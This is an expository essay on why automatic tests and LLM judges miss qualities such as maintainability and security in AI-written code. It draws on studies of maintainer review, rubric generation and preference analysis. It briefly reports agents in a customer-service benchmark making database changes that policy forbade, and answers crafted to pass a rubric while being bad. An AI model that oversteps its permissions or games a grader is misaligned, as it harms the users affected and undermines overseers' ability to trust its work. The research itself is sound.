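A cruder version of the last method, in which the judge model extracted the facts itself, reached 80%. The model therefore had much of the necessary ability, but asking it for one overall score had hidden this. The problem is still far from solved for everyday use. Among the methods with a tolerable rate of false alarms, the one that detected the most omissions flagged 36.9% of incomplete notes and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones.

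Judges' failure to catch one kind of omission looks more like a real inability. Even with extended reasoning, they did no better than chance when the fact was missing from its proper place but restated elsewhere in the note.

Before calling a quality undetectable, an experimenter should ask the judge the direct question again, with more reasoning and in a more concrete form. Another easy check is to have the judge do the task itself. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), an expensive judge praised a bug because its own solutions contained the same misconception. It solved the task in only one of three attempts, while a cheaper judge solved it every time and was harder to fool. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from two judges and three attempts at each task.

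Even if the grade repeatedly fails to change with the quality, that only shows that information about the quality doesn't affect the grade. Agolli distinguishes between information that a system contains, information that shapes its conclusions, and information available to its self-assessment. An agent could write tidy code by habit and still be unable to grade tidiness.

### An experiment on the import module

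The company could start with thirty modules that the import agent wrote and that pass their tests but are hard to change. A programmer writes a tidy version of each module that behaves the same way, then makes two copies of the tidy version. The programmer pads one copy with redundant comments until it is as long as the original, and adds a bug to the other that makes it drop some rows. Other programmers add a column to a sample of the modules to confirm that the messy ones take much longer to change and that the padding makes no difference.

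The agent grades each version in a fresh session, with the authors' names removed. It first gives an overall grade out of ten. In a separate session, it grades only how easy the module would be for a programmer to change. It repeats each grade, which shows how much the grades vary by chance. The results might look like this:

| Version | Overall grade | Ease of change, if the agent can judge it | Ease of change, if it can't |
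|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Padded | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Messy | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Broken | 3 | 8 | 7 |

Padding adds a point to the overall grade without improving the work, so that point is irrelevant variance. The tidy and messy versions receive the same grade, which shows that the grade leaves out maintainability, but the broken version's low grade shows that it does respond to other damage.

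If the agent can judge ease of change, asking about it directly produces a five-point gap between the tidy and messy versions. The gap is a better measure than either grade alone, because a harsher agent might take two points off every version. The broken version should keep its 8, since its bug doesn't make it harder to add a column. If its grade also falls, the agent may be marking down any fault it finds.

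An agent that guesses will rank the tidy version higher in about 15 of 30 pairs, and will do so in 21 or more only about 2% of the time. If the agent does no better than guessing, the company should repeat the question with more time to reason and a concrete first step, such as listing every line that would have to change when a supplier adds a column. If the agent then grades the tidy versions higher, the earlier failure came from the prompt or a lack of effort. If it still doesn't, the most likely explanation is that it can't judge maintainability.

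The import agent wrote the messy versions and a programmer edited the tidy ones, so the agent might be able to recognise tidier code but still grade its own work higher. An agent built on a different company's model should therefore grade the same modules. If only the outside agent prefers the tidy versions, the import agent may be favouring its own work, or it may just be a worse judge.

### Damage that nobody planted

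Planted faults are often easier to spot than natural ones. The 2026 judges in Lukassen and colleagues' study noticed deliberately broken reasoning 89 to 97% of the time, but at least one example was obviously wrong because it used unicorn horns to calculate the price of a magazine. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) compares planted and natural errors in a system that withholds doubtful answers to database questions. The system withheld 70 to 90% of answers with planted errors of the kinds an LLM judge checked for, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model produced itself. It also withheld at least a third of correct answers, so it was not much better than chance at catching natural errors. The import experiment partly avoids this problem because the agent wrote the messy modules during its ordinary work.

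As with a hidden grader, these experiments can only test a quality the experimenter thought of in advance. If all thirty modules write suppliers' bank details to an unprotected log file, the tidy versions do too, because the programmer kept their behaviour the same. Comparing the versions therefore cannot show whether the agent's grade would respond to the problem.

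## Expert review of work that passed the automatic test

A programmer might refuse to put one of the import modules into service after finding suppliers' bank details in an unprotected log, even though nobody had asked about security. This is *holistic review*, in which an expert judges whether work is fit for use without being limited to a fixed list of checks. It is slower and less consistent than running tests, but the expert can consider qualities that nobody thought to measure.

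### Patches that passed every test but were not ready

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 compared holistic review with automatic tests. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects in its earlier trial of developer productivity. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours per task, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks, and METR ran the original developers' tests, which the agent never saw.

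The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its runs, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed one run from each of 15 tasks. They judged that none of the patches, including the four that had passed every test, was ready to merge into the project's main code without substantial extra work.

| Problem | 11 patches that failed the tests | 4 patches that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
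| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Except for core function, the rates are similar in the two columns, so passing the tests was a poor indicator of whether a patch had the other four problems. But only four patches passed, so a single patch changes a rate in that group by 25 percentage points.

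METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make a patch mergeable, and 26 minutes if the patch had passed the tests. That is a third of the average time a developer had taken to do the whole task, so the tests had missed a good deal of work. Even the quickest to fix of the four patches that passed would take 15 minutes. But METR calls these estimates very rough, and the people who made the estimates had not written the original code.

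One of the four patches added a function for slicing text that contains emoji. It passed 26 test cases, and METR judged its core code functionally identical to the human version. But the patch was longer, repeated checks it didn't need, and didn't use an existing function in the project that did part of the job.

Some of these failures involved a quality that had been mentioned to the agent. METR instructed it to run any style checks the project had, yet three of the four patches still had formatting, style-check or typing errors.

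The reviewers were also unsure what the projects required. In another task, the agent's function returned the list it had processed, while the human version returned nothing. The tests did not check the return value, and METR could not tell from the instructions which version was right. A maintainer, who helps decide which changes enter a project, would probably have known.

### Maintainers who did not know the author

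METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a review by four active maintainers of three Python projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real requests for changes to software. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged.

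METR told the maintainers that humans had written some of the patches, but not which ones. The maintainers may still have guessed, because AI-written code has recognisable patterns and they might have remembered code from their own projects. They reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, but could not run the projects' automatic checks. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests. This favoured the agents, since all four passing patches in the earlier study had lacked adequate tests.

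The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their projects had merged every one. An equally good AI patch would therefore also fail review about a third of the time. To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. The averages implied by its published results show the effect:

- About 58% of the AI patches passed the tests, and maintainers accepted about 23%, a gap of 35 points.
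- 23 / 0.68 = 34, so the adjusted acceptance rate is 34% and the gap shrinks to 24 points.

The test pass rate needs no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

The adjustment accounts for good patches that maintainers reject, but not for mistaken acceptances. If maintainers also accepted one in ten of the unacceptable patches that passed the tests, the gap would be about 28 points.

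METR counted patches that failed the tests as rejections, so it could have missed good work that the tests wrongly failed. But when maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed, covering 27 issues, they found valid work for only one issue.

The maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection: the patch did not solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor, for example because it ignored the project's conventions. The first two reasons concern function, which the tests were supposed to cover. The 24-point gap therefore arose partly because the tests left out some dimensions of quality and partly because they had too few cases to catch every functional failure.

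The mix of these reasons varied by model. Reviewers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its failures were purely about code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

The gap also varied by project. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the pytest gap may partly reflect that person's standards.

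Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review, so METR does not claim that agents cannot pass one. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems. If so, the agents could have met these standards but did not know to aim for them. The study cannot confirm this, because METR didn't ask the agents to judge their own patches.

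### Newer models

The most recent model in METR's review was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and there seems to be no direct replication with later models. *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a reanalysis of METR's data, found no improvement in merge rates over more than a year and noted that nobody had measured newer models' merge rates as carefully. METR itself found only weak evidence about the trend, which changed with the choice of models.

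The closest follow-up, *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), presents a benchmark from Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent. For the benchmark, more than 20 maintainers set out what they would require before merging a change. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model tested in June 2026, scored 51.8% across all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

In one task, an agent had to send every warning through a single new function. When a warning had several lines, Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The output was the same, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new destination. The maintainer had made this a reason to refuse the patch.

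FrontierCode shows that newer models still fell short of maintainers' standards on difficult tasks. But programs and an LLM judge applied those standards, so FrontierCode's scores are not comparable with METR's 24-point gap.

Merge rates from everyday work cannot replace a new review either. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) found no rise in merge rates when developers moved to newer models, but the projects were already merging nearly everything. A merge is also weak evidence that anyone checked the improvement. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of coding agents' performance fixes, found no association between including a test and being merged. In most of the fixes, the included tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they could not show that the fix worked.

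Some maintainers have seen AI fixes improve. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) wrote that they had gone from plainly wrong to roughly right within a year. This is one person's experience with one project, but it is a reason not to assume METR's figures still hold.

### Separate verdicts on task, policy and commitment

Reviewers can also judge several qualities separately. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, studied agents on tau2-bench, a benchmark where they serve simulated airline and shop customers and can change the company's database. Im scored 2,160 conversations with three kinds of evaluator:

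- The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database and the required actions with the correct ones.
- An LLM judge reads the conversation, either with or without the company's policy.
- A rule called the boundary evaluator checks only whether the agent changed the database when the task called for a change, and left it alone otherwise.

Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing the evaluators' verdicts. They judged whether the agent had handled the request correctly (task), followed the company's rules (policy), and correctly decided whether to change the database (commitment). In 13 of the 68 conversations where the agent got the task right, it failed on policy or commitment.

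The table shows how often each evaluator's verdict matched the human labels, with results weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations. The last row is for a rule that passes everything.

| Evaluator | Task | Policy | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own scoring | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| LLM judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| LLM judge with the policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Boundary evaluator | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
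| Always "yes" | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

No evaluator did better on policy than a baseline that passes every conversation. The LLM judge barely beat that baseline on the task, even though it repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time.

In 11 of the labelled conversations, the agent made a change it should have refused, such as cancelling a reservation that the airline's rules did not allow it to cancel. The LLM judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy. The boundary evaluator was certain to catch all 11, because Im defined these cases partly by an unexpected change to the database. A fairer comparison uses all 53 wrong decisions about commitment. The benchmark's scoring caught 40, the boundary evaluator 24 and the LLM judge 8.

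That judge was a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-5.6 Sol did better, passing 6 of the 11 forbidden changes without the policy and none with it. But with the policy it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that were right in all three respects, up from 11 without it. As in Fox and colleagues' experiment, drawing the judge's attention to a quality mostly made it harsher.

The human labels are an imperfect standard. The two annotators, Im and a colleague, agreed on 84% of conversations for the task and 75% for commitment, but initially on only 65% for policy.

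### Experts and agents with the same rubric

Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RSI-Forge*, compared experts with AI judges more directly. They used agents to turn published papers into automatically scored research tasks for other agents to practise on. One agent built each task, and another had to approve it after a series of automatic checks. Both agents used Claude Opus 5 in the main run, so the model was grading its own work.

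Experts with doctorates in the relevant fields then rated 90 of the approved tasks, with one expert per task. Three agent judges rated the same tasks using the same nine-part rubric. These were some of the average ratings, out of 5:

| Part of the rubric | Experts | Agent judges |
|---|---|---|
| One idea cannot exhaust the task | 3.09 | 3.98 |
| Resists shortcuts | 4.09 | 4.67 |
| Faithful to the source paper | 3.72 | 4.22 |
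| Measures what the field would report | 4.40 | 4.49 |
| Distinguishes better attempts from worse ones | 4.74 | 4.65 |
| All nine parts | 4.24 | 4.54 |

Scores differed most on whether a task needs more than one idea. On this part of the rubric, a task scores 1 if a single change captures most of the possible improvement, and 5 if progress requires several independent ideas. One expert gave a task a 1 because a search method supplied with it achieved about 69% of the possible improvement in five minutes of computing.

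That expert also cited results in which AI systems had reached the target score in their first session. The agent judges had no such results, so some of the gap may come from the experts' extra information rather than better judgement. Leaving out the most generous judge reduces the gap from 0.89 to 0.69 points.

The experts' written reasons are more informative than their average scores. One task came from a paper on decoding brain recordings, but the task's builder had replaced the real recordings with small sets of artificial data. The expert gave it 2 for faithfulness, while the agent judges averaged 4.5. Another expert noticed that a task supplied details that would let a solution score well without estimating the quantity it was meant to. Wang, Yi and colleagues accepted this as a defect.

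The ratings show that putting a quality on the rubric is not enough to make agents judge it as experts do. They cannot reveal a quality missing from the rubric, because all nine qualities rated were already on it.

### How a review can reveal an unlisted quality

A rubric score reflects only the rubric's criteria. Asking a maintainer "would you merge this patch?" helps because the maintainer can consider anything that might cause trouble later, including problems that nobody listed.

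An expert reviewer can even question the task itself. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, describes AI-written code for the database engine DataFusion that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, or a problem nobody has. More tests of the same behaviour wouldn't reveal this, because the code does what its author intended.

The question works best when the reviewer will be affected by the answer. METR's maintainers made hypothetical decisions, so accepting a bad patch had no consequences for them. They might have reviewed the patches more carefully if they had expected to maintain the code.

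A refusal shows that something is wrong, but without a written reason it doesn't show which quality is missing. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that maintainers gave no reason for most of the AI-written changes they closed or labelled as slop. Some of the reasons they did give were as vague as "looks AI to me".

An evaluator can also describe a problem in its written comments but not count it in its verdict. In Anthropic's early runs, the evaluator logged real problems in work it approved.

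It also helps if the reviewers did not write the metric. Whoever chose the forty sample files has probably tested for the problems they could think of. A programmer from another team might think of different ones, and so find differences between modules that the tests rate as equal. In the 2025 study, METR's staff chose the five kinds of problem and reviewed the work themselves. In the 2026 study, the maintainers applied their own projects' standards, many of which the benchmark's tests did not check.

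### What fixed categories lose

Suppose a reviewer rejects the import module because it writes bank details to an unprotected log. If METR's categories are the only options, the reviewer has to choose "code quality" or "other", and the security hole is counted alongside complaints about indentation. The company would see one more rejection without learning that its metric left out security.

Recording only the main reason loses more information. If the module also drops some rows, the reviewer will probably choose core function as the main reason, and the problem with the bank details won't be counted. A table of main reasons can therefore make a quality look unimportant just because patches that lack it tend to have worse faults too.

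Broad categories also hide differences between problems. METR's 2025 category "other code quality" included code that was verbose, brittle, hard to read or hard to maintain. Two of the four patches that passed the tests had a problem in this category, but the count doesn't show whether it was the same one. METR warned that its five categories captured only the most obvious problems, and that a patch might still be unacceptable even with all of them fixed.

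Im's study shows how people trying to agree on a category can narrow it and gain little consistency. The annotators agreed poorly on policy, so they met and decided to judge only whether the final result complied with the rules. An agent that broke a rule and then corrected itself would now pass. Raw agreement rose from 65% to 74%, but agreement beyond chance stayed at about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

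Categories are still useful for counting, as long as researchers keep the original comments. That lets them sort the comments again when they notice a new kind of problem, or turn them into tests, as *SWE-Gate* (2026) does with maintainers' requests for changes.

### Disagreement, taste and blind spots

Reviewers often disagree. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a study by Le and colleagues in which 35 professional developers judged whether 189 patches were correct. Five developers judged each patch, and all five agreed on 62.4% of the patches. Agreement can be this low even if each developer seldom dissents. If each independently departed from the common view 9% of the time, all five would agree on about 62% of patches. However, these developers were judging only correctness, and they might have disagreed more about whether a patch was good enough to merge.

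METR's 68% acceptance rate for human patches also makes the disagreement look larger than it was. The maintainers rated those patches, on average, 90% of the way to mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over finishing touches.

Reviewing more patches reduces the effect of random disagreement, but not the effect of tastes that reviewers share. If maintainers dislike the way AI models tend to write code, they may reject sound patches even without knowing who wrote them. Dividing by 0.68 would not correct for this, because the human patches do not have that style. One safeguard is to ask reviewers what problems a patch would cause, and for whom. Someone can then check a specific claim, such as that adding a column would require changes in eleven places.

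A company that wants to estimate what share of its modules are acceptable needs reviewers who apply similar standards. To find a quality the automatic test leaves out, it may need only one reviewer. If one programmer in five mentions the bank details in the log, the other four programmers' silence is no evidence that the log is safe, and the company can open the log and check.

But all five programmers may miss it. In Le and colleagues' study, automatically generated tests exposed errors in the labels of several patches that earlier checks had accepted. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that the odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for merged AI changes as for human changes, and that little at the time of merging distinguished those that would need one. A review can reveal a quality that the metric omits, but it cannot establish that the metric omits nothing else.

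### Choosing what to review

Expert review takes a lot of effort, and the volume of AI-written code has added to the work. Lamb reports that DataFusion had about 500 proposed changes waiting by mid-October 2026, up from 300 in the summer, and that creating a change took much less effort than reviewing it. In a survey of 239 practitioners, Roy (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, found that the effort of reviewing AI-written changes depended on whether the contributor had explained the change, tested it beyond the automatic checks and taken responsibility for it afterwards. When the contributor had not done these things, the reviewer had to do that work.

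A company can save money by sending experts only the work that AI judges find doubtful, but it may then miss the faults it most needs to find. In *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark of security repairs, an expert reviewed a patch only if two AI ratings of it differed by more than 20 points out of 100. Experts found that 8 of the 100 patches that passed the tests were incomplete. There could be more, because experts did not see a faulty patch if both ratings were similarly high.

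A random sample avoids this problem. Suppose one import module in twenty has a security hole, and a reviewer notices such a hole half the time. Each review then has a 2.5% chance of finding one. The chance of finding at least one is 53% after 30 reviews and 92% after 100. If the reviewers never notice this kind of hole, more reviews by the same people won't help, so the company should vary the reviewers as well as the modules.

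## Searches for criteria that nobody had listed

A programmer who finds bank details in a log has also found a criterion that the company's metric lacked. The company could search for such criteria instead of waiting for a reviewer to run into them. It could have a model write a long list of criteria and compare the list with an expert's. Or it could collect experts' overall judgements first, then work out which qualities the experts were responding to.

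### Five ways of searching the same documents

Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, had a model write criteria for legal due diligence, the checks a company makes before a merger or a large contract. The tasks came from Harvey LAB, a public collection of legal tasks, each with source documents and a rubric written by practitioners. One task asks for a memo on a proposed vendor contract. Its eight documents include the draft contract and internal emails, and its rubric has 73 criteria, such as stating the contract's total value of $43.2 million.

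The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never saw the rubrics. It searched for criteria in five ways:

1. It read the task and documents and proposed criteria freely, in four separate runs.
2. It went through the contracts provision by provision and wrote checks for the obligations.
3. It followed each person, company or other entity across the documents, looking for inconsistencies.
4. It took facts stated in the documents and asked whether the finished work should reflect them.
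5. It returned to criteria it had already written and added missing details, such as amounts and dates.

Comparing documents can produce criteria that no single document suggests. If the text of a report mentions seven retention awards worth $1.85 million, and a table lists six worth $1.775 million, a good memo should point out the mismatch.

After removing duplicates, the system had between 336 and 478 candidate criteria per task. On four tasks not used to develop the system, these candidates covered 87.6% of the practitioners' criteria, a *recall* of 0.876. When the same model wrote a rubric in a single call, its average recall across the three types of task was 0.782, compared with 0.872 for the five searches. Most of that difference came from one governance task, where recall rose from 0.661 to 0.864.

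Searching in new directions improved recall much more than generating more criteria along the existing ones. Going through provisions added 10 percentage points, following entities added 9 and checking facts added 6. Generating more criteria along the existing directions added at most 1.5 points, as one would expect from the join criterion if repeated searches mostly find the same things.

Four hundred criteria are too many for grading a memo, so the system also had to choose among them. It ranked the criteria by how closely each resembled its five nearest neighbours in the pool. For comparison, Karkehabadi and colleagues also ranked the candidates using the practitioners' rubric, each time adding the candidate that covered the most rubric criteria not yet covered.

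| Criteria kept | Recall with the system's ranking | Recall when the ranking uses the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.445 |
| 30 | 0.243 | 0.816 |
| 60 | 0.349 | 0.876 |
| 200 | 0.722 | 0.876 |

A company without a rubric can't use a ranking that depends on one, but that ranking shows that the missing criteria were already in the pool. The system's own ranking favours ideas that the model repeated. A criterion that came up once, in one contract, has few close neighbours and ends up near the bottom, even if it is very important. Having a language model prune the list gave worse results than leaving it unpruned.

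The exact figures are provisional because there were only four test tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol itself judged whether its criteria matched the practitioners', with no human check.

This kind of comparison also treats the practitioners' rubric as complete. Recall measures how many of their criteria the model rediscovered. If the model proposed a criterion that they had all overlooked, it would match nothing and count as a mistake. Finding criteria that nobody has listed therefore requires reading the model's unmatched candidates.

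### When a model's own rubric misleads it

A common way to generate a rubric is to show a model only the user's request. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), for example, prompts the model to outline a strong answer, list the most likely failures, and then write four to seven criteria that a judge can check one at a time.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, compared such rubrics with human ones on 1,147 pairs of answers. The human annotators also worked from the request alone. Seven models then chose the better answer in each pair with no rubric, with their own rubric, or with the human one. These are the results for four of them:

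| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Across all seven, the judge was 22 to 28 points more accurate with the human rubric than with its own. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered only 26 to 54% of the human criteria, and the best one started from general criteria that people had chosen. Sampling more rubrics didn't help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four rubrics to 46.8% with 32.

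In one case, a user asked for code to convert SQL database queries to another format "to handle all the cases", which is unrealistic. The human rubric required the answer to state this. The model's rubric checked for particular software libraries and design patterns, so it favoured an answer that falsely claimed to cover everything over one that explained the limits. In another case, a user asked what 120,000 would yield in savings over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the model's rubric rewarded correct arithmetic on an invented one.

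Most of the judges applied the human criteria well, so they could assess many qualities they had failed to list. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that models are better at judging items than at listing them. Some of the human criteria also gave the judges information, such as the fact that a request was impossible, so part of the improvement came from that information rather than from being asked about the right qualities.

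A poor rubric can make a judge less accurate than no rubric at all. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested two older judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, on two sets of paired answers. Rubrics written from the request alone lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points for both judges on both sets. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions, GPT-4o fell from 55.6% to 42.9%. Rubrics written with access to eight sample answers raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench to 66.8%, but in the other three combinations of judge and set they still did slightly worse than no rubric.

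It is unclear why self-written rubrics helped Zhang and colleagues' judges but hurt Shen and colleagues'. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose pairs in which the worse answer tended to look better, so a judge with no rubric had more to gain from any checklist. Ties may also matter, because a few generic criteria will often give both answers the same score. If Shen and colleagues counted ties as errors, that would help explain an accuracy below 50%.

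Shen and colleagues got better results by refining the criteria. If more than two of the eight sample answers met a criterion, a model split it into finer ones. The method also dropped near-duplicates and any criterion that favoured a weak model's answers over a strong model's. With these rubrics, GPT-4o reached 73.3% on JudgeBench. But the filter that compares the weak and strong models could remove a criterion for a real quality, such as brevity, if the strong model writes needlessly long answers.

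### Attacking a rubric

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for omissions in rubrics by trying to cheat them. One of their example rubrics, for a question about France's capital, omits a criterion. It checks only whether the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Another rubric has a criterion that is too vague. It asks for a definition of convergence without saying what a correct definition contains, so a wrong one passes.

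The method starts with a rubric. A model writes an answer that meets every criterion but is still bad, and a separate judge confirms that the fault is real and serious. Another model then revises the rubric, and the revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the new criteria. The cycle repeats up to seven times.

On nine sets of paired answers, rubrics written directly from the request picked the better answer 70.1% of the time on average, while rubrics that had been attacked and repaired did so 77.1% of the time. When the model wrote sample answers without trying to exploit the rubric, the figure was 72.8%, so the attacks seem to have done more than supply extra examples.

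This is a practical way for an agent to find qualities that it can judge but has not listed. It is less useful for qualities that the agent can't judge, because the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote the attacks, confirmed the faults and repaired the rubrics. If the model doesn't recognise when code is hard to change, it is unlikely to attack a rubric with such code, and its quality judge would not mark the code down if it did.

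### Audits of what evaluations cover

An auditor can also check a collection of evaluations against a list of what they ought to measure. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers on evaluating agents. Of these, 83% used technical measures such as task success, 53% covered safety, and 30% covered human-centred qualities such as trust and usability. Only 15% combined technical and human-centred measures, and 5% followed agents over time.

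The exact percentages are doubtful. The review also reports human-centred measures in 34% of academic papers and 57% of industry papers. Both figures are higher than the overall one, which is possible only if many papers belonged to neither group. Even so, technical measures are much more common in both sets of figures.

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks into categories from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code lists 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies that bear on serious risks. Three capabilities had no questions: evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and automated AI research. Autonomy had five questions and offensive hacking had 31.

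Other tests may still cover the capabilities that had zero questions here. The six benchmarks consist of written questions, which are a poor way to find out whether a system can copy itself, and Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks. High counts can mislead too. More than 100,000 questions were counted as testing the tendency to hallucinate, mostly because the sorting treated a wrong answer to an exam question as a hallucination. Most of the 9,502 questions on handling several media described pictures or diagrams in words.

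The import company could run a similar audit in an afternoon by comparing its forty tests with ISO/IEC's nine quality characteristics. It would immediately see that the tests don't cover maintainability or security. But the audit can't find a quality that the standard also leaves out, such as delivering rows in the order the finance team relies on.

Sometimes there is no list of criteria to check against because nobody has defined the concept being measured. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. They found that many definitions were contested or missing, and that only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured its intended concept. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers state which aspects of a concept they exclude, which would make many omissions visible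 without a search.

### Criteria that emerge during grading

People may not know their criteria for judging work until they see some of it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes people setting up automatic graders for language-model outputs. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to grade some before they knew what their criteria were. Their criteria changed as they graded, which the paper calls *criteria drift*. One participant could refine a criterion only after grading several outputs.

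Another participant gave an output a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier grades, not because it was bad. The same desire for consistency could keep a grader from applying a new criterion. A programmer who has approved ten modules that log bank details may hesitate to reject an eleventh for the same flaw.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) questions whether such drift is always progress. When domain experts and lay users reviewed outputs, they added criteria but mentioned some earlier themes less often, possibly because the examples narrowed their attention. Language models also tend to fit their criteria to the outputs they are shown. It is therefore safer to keep the original list, add the new criteria to it, and test them all on a fresh batch of work. A new criterion that never matters there may have described one odd output, or it may describe a serious fault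 too rare to appear in a small batch.

### Working backwards from preferences

People's choices can reveal criteria that they never state. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* describes a method that doesn't need a list of criteria in advance. It converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning. A type of neural network called a sparse autoencoder then turns these numbers into features, only a few of which apply to any one answer. The method selects the features that predict people's choices and describes them in words, for example "provides a multi-paragraph response using headers". In six datasets, five to ten such features accounted for much of the signal in people's preferences.

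In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) extended this to seven datasets. They found that users of LMArena, a site where people vote between chatbots, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. After the researchers relabelled the harmful examples, safety improved by 37% with no loss in general performance. They also found that Reddit users like jokes and informality, while annotators in two other datasets dislike them.

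A feature can predict preferences without being a reason for them. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) used 50 automatically discovered features to predict preferences in two datasets. In one, the feature with the largest positive weight was "includes educational content". In the other, it was "conveys surprise or unexpectedness", which hardly anyone would put in a rubric. Surprise might accompany something else that readers valued. Such features are best treated as candidate criteria until they are tested.

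*Inverse Constitutional AI* turns a set of human choices into a short list of written principles, then checks how well a language model can reproduce the choices from the principles alone. Choices that the model can't reproduce may depend on a principle missing from the list, or they may be inconsistent.

All these methods can find a quality only if it influenced somebody's choice. If the people comparing two import modules saw only the imported rows, their preferences contain no information about the log.

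### Equal scores and a shared preference

Suppose the company scores modules on correctness, documentation and style. It picks four pairs in which the two modules match on all three scores, then asks ten programmers which module in each pair they would deploy.

| Pair | Scores of both modules | Programmers choosing the first | Module that logs bank details |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 7, 8 | 9 | Second |
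| 2 | 8, 8, 6 | 10 | Second |
| 3 | 9, 6, 7 | 5 | Neither |
| 4 | 7, 7, 7 | 6 | Both |

If the programmers were guessing, about 2% of pairs would split 9 to 1 or wider, and the chance of at least two such splits in four pairs would be about 0.3%. The programmers are probably responding to something the scores don't measure. The modules have to match on each criterion, not just in total, because otherwise the programmers might simply be weighting the criteria differently.

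At first the company wouldn't know what belongs in the last column. It could ask the programmers for reasons, as METR asked maintainers why they rejected patches, or look for differences between the chosen and rejected modules. It could then remove the logging from the second module in pair 1 and ask ten other programmers to choose between the modules. If they split about evenly, the logging explains the preference.

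If the preference persists, it may have another source. The scale may be too coarse, since two modules that both score 9 for correctness can still differ slightly. The programmers may also share a taste unrelated to how well a module serves the company.

With more modules, the company can estimate how much its rubric leaves out. Suppose two programmers independently give each of 100 modules an overall rating out of ten. The company finds the weights that best predict these ratings:

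overall rating = weighted sum of the criteria + remainder

Suppose each programmer's ratings have a variance of 4.0 and the rubric's weighted sum accounts for 2.4 of it, or 60%. The other 1.6 is a mixture of unlisted qualities, personal taste and random error. Taste and error shouldn't carry over from one programmer to the other, so the covariance of their residuals estimates how much of the 1.6 they share. If the covariance is 1.0, a quarter of the total variance comes from something that both programmers respond to and the weighted sum misses. If it is close to zero, adding criteria is unlikely to help much.

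A shared remainder can appear even when no criterion is missing. For example, a programmer may reject any module that drops rows, however tidy it is, and a weighted sum can't represent that rule. The estimate can also miss a serious omission. If all 100 modules log bank details, the problem lowers every rating equally and adds nothing to the variance.

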